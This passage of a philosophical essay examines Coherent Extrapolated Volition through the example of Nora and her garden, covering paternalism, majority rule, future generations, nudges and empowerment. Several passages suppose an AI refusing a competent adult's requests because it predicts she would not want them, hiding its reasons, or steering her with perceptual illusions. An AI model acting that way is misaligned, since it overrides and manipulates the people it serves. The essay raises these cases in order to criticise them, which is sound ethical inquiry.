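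The lack of a special rule is also a weakness. A young person who turns eighteen can vote whether or not her parents like her opinions. Under CEV, Nora's decisions would carry their full weight only once they matched her extrapolated volition. If she kept asking for help that the AI predicted she wouldn't want, it would keep treating her as not yet grown up. CEV's defender can reply that the AI compares her decisions with her own standard, not a parent's. But she can't check the comparison, and disagreeing with it won't give her decisions full weight any sooner.

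Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who object. An AI that waited for people to mature would in effect treat some adults as children. Many of them might be content with this during an epidemic. To make it acceptable for longer, the AI would probably have to give people some way to call the vote themselves.

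Critics may object even more to Yudkowsky's wish that a CEV should "shut up and help". He worried that people would ask it for answers instead of thinking for themselves. He also thought they shouldn't argue with it, because they would be inventing reasons against conclusions they might otherwise have reached. He compared a CEV that argued to the imaginary gods who give people orders and demand their allegiance. He thought a CEV would have no moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match what it did.

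This would protect people's thinking but make it harder for them to object. Dworkin counts lying, physical force, and withholding information that someone has a right to as clear cases of interference. If the AI refused to help Nora and wouldn't say why, she couldn't correct a mistake it had made about her or try to change its mind. She would be like the man at the bridge, held back by a stranger who had decided it was better not to send for the interpreter.

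Yudkowsky's worry applies mainly to philosophy. An AI could tell Nora that it wouldn't do the weeding, for how long, and which prediction about her it was relying on, without telling her how to live. He wanted people to be able to understand and predict the background rules, so he presumably wouldn't have minded the AI telling her about the refusal and how long it would last. Telling her the prediction is a harder case, because once Nora knows what the AI expects her to want, she may start wanting it or refuse out of spite.

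### The libertarian's question

A reader named Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that parts of the paper made him very uncomfortable, though he couldn't say exactly why. In one of those passages, Yudkowsky imagined discovering later that he was among the 5% whose philosophy works out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He wrote "The hell with it", because that outcome was better than being dead.

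Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and disliked seeing CEV put them to a vote. But he argued that an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believed in them, so if most of extrapolated humanity didn't, the rights might be outvoted. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves." Rovner decided that he must be a libertarian himself, and said that libertarianism was about not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

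The reply is clever, but it equates two quite different impositions. Somebody has to give way under either rule, as Yudkowsky says, but letting a majority run Nora's garden takes away her control over part of her own life, while letting her run it only stops other people from running it for her.

Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure. He thought that removing every effect people have on one another without consent would destroy a good deal of human nature, including some of the better parts. Given his uncertainty, he preferred to start with a collective procedure, because people could switch from it to individual ones but not back. If only the opposite switch were possible, he said, he would have recommended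 starting with individual procedures.

Suppose that, on reflection, 95% of people would want a world in which everyone grows some of their own food, but Nora wouldn't. If the others want this because they need the food, they have outvoted her, and she can complain of unfairness but not of paternalism. If they want it because they think gardening would be good for her, it is paternalism. The usual defence of CEV, that she would want this on reflection, fails because the AI has found that she wouldn't, so she has given neither actual nor hypothetical consent.

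Yudkowsky's way out doesn't help her much, because only the majority can take it, and people who are sure that gardening is good for everyone have little reason to vote for leaving her alone. Cederborg's proposal to ignore hostile wishes about a person wouldn't protect her either, since the majority wishes her well. A Last Judge could reject the outcome, but only as a whole, including whatever it did about disease.

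When Yudkowsky asked whether people were sure they didn't want a "tyranny of the 95% majority", he was thinking of infants and of people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. Some of them may be unable even to want rescue, so somebody else has to want it for them. Nora, however, can judge well for herself. The programmers could therefore add a rule letting a majority decide for people who lack judgement but not for informed adults whose choices affect only themselves. They would have to define who counts as informed and which choices affect only one person, and Yudkowsky expected to get such things wrong. He may have been right, but leaving the rule out also risks a serious mistake that would harm Nora.

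People who aren't born yet have even less say. Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation of "conditioners" who gain the power to determine what all later generations will value. He contrasted a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about, with old birds teaching young ones to fly. Carlsmith finds the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal noticeably similar to the conditioners. He adds that even if everyone alive took part in the decision, they would be few compared with the people it affected later.

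Nora's great-grandchildren might grow up content never to touch a spade because her generation arranged things that way. Their contentment wouldn't show that anybody had considered their wishes. Lewis thought that only an objective morality, binding on both sides, could keep such influence from being tyranny. Carlsmith disputes much of Lewis's argument but takes the worry seriously. He also points out that people who build powerful AI can't simply decline to influence its values, because values it got through carelessness could be disastrous. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would be temporary, which would reduce the problem if the first generation didn't use it to settle too much.

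### Helpers that judge less

The simplest alternative is for the AI to do what people ask. Nora would get her weeding done, and nobody would have to predict what she might think in fifty years. But Fred would get the empty box, and someone who misunderstood a dangerous wish would have it granted. The AI could avoid some of these results by explaining the risks first and refusing only requests that would kill or permanently injure the person who made them. It would still let people make many smaller mistakes.

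Even this AI would have to decide what to do when nobody had asked for anything. If it weeds Nora's garden until she tells it to stop, she may never find out whether she likes gardening, but if it waits for her to ask, she may spend her retirement weeding out of habit. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a similar point about human institutions, arguing that any arrangement makes some choices more likely than others. They defend *nudges*, which change how options are presented without forbidding any of them. For example, employers can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, which raises savings.

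Nudges can be manipulative too. One of Dworkin's examples is a road with lane lines painted closer together before a sharp bend, so that drivers think they are going faster than they are and slow down. An AI could use a similar illusion to get Nora into the garden. A default that she can see and change respects her more.

A more liberal approach would give each person a protected area of life where she could do as she liked. The AI would stop other people from interfering with Nora's body, home or garden and otherwise leave her alone. *Position* proposes a modest version of this, a floor of honesty and predictable rules. The great advantage of the liberal approach is that people don't have to agree about what makes a life good. But it would let Nora ruin her own life within the protected area, and someone would have to decide where the boundaries were. The AI could protect her right to keep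 her garden, but in a village like Luca's it would have to decide whether he had a right to stay in bed or his neighbours had a right to a shared harvest. Whoever enforced the boundaries would also need enough power to violate them.

A third approach is to increase what people can do without judging what they ought to do. AI researchers have a measure for this called *empowerment*, which is roughly how much influence a person's actions can have on what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to a different result, it is the logarithm of the number of results. If Nora can get to four places on a free afternoon, and the AI repairs her bicycle so that she can get to eight, her empowerment rises by one bit:

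before: log₂ 4 = 2 bits

after: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

The AI doesn't need to know which place she prefers. But people often want to use up their options. If Nora plants an oak in her only sunny bed, she can no longer grow roses or beans there, so an AI that aimed only to maximize her options would try to keep the bed empty. If the AI measured her options by what she believed she could do, it might raise her score by persuading her that she could grow bananas in Norway. And for people who enjoy a struggle, the extra options would include the shortcuts they were trying to avoid.

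The measure also depends on judgements about what matters. A choice among eight careers and a choice among eight brands of compost both come to three bits, so somebody has to decide that the careers count for more, just as somebody has to decide which boundaries to protect. The AI could ask Nora which options she would hate to lose. She might say that she wants to keep the use of her knees and a garden to look at, and doesn't care if she forgets how to prune. The AI could accept that answer as her decision, but if it corrects the answer because she would miss the pruning, it is extrapolating her volition again.
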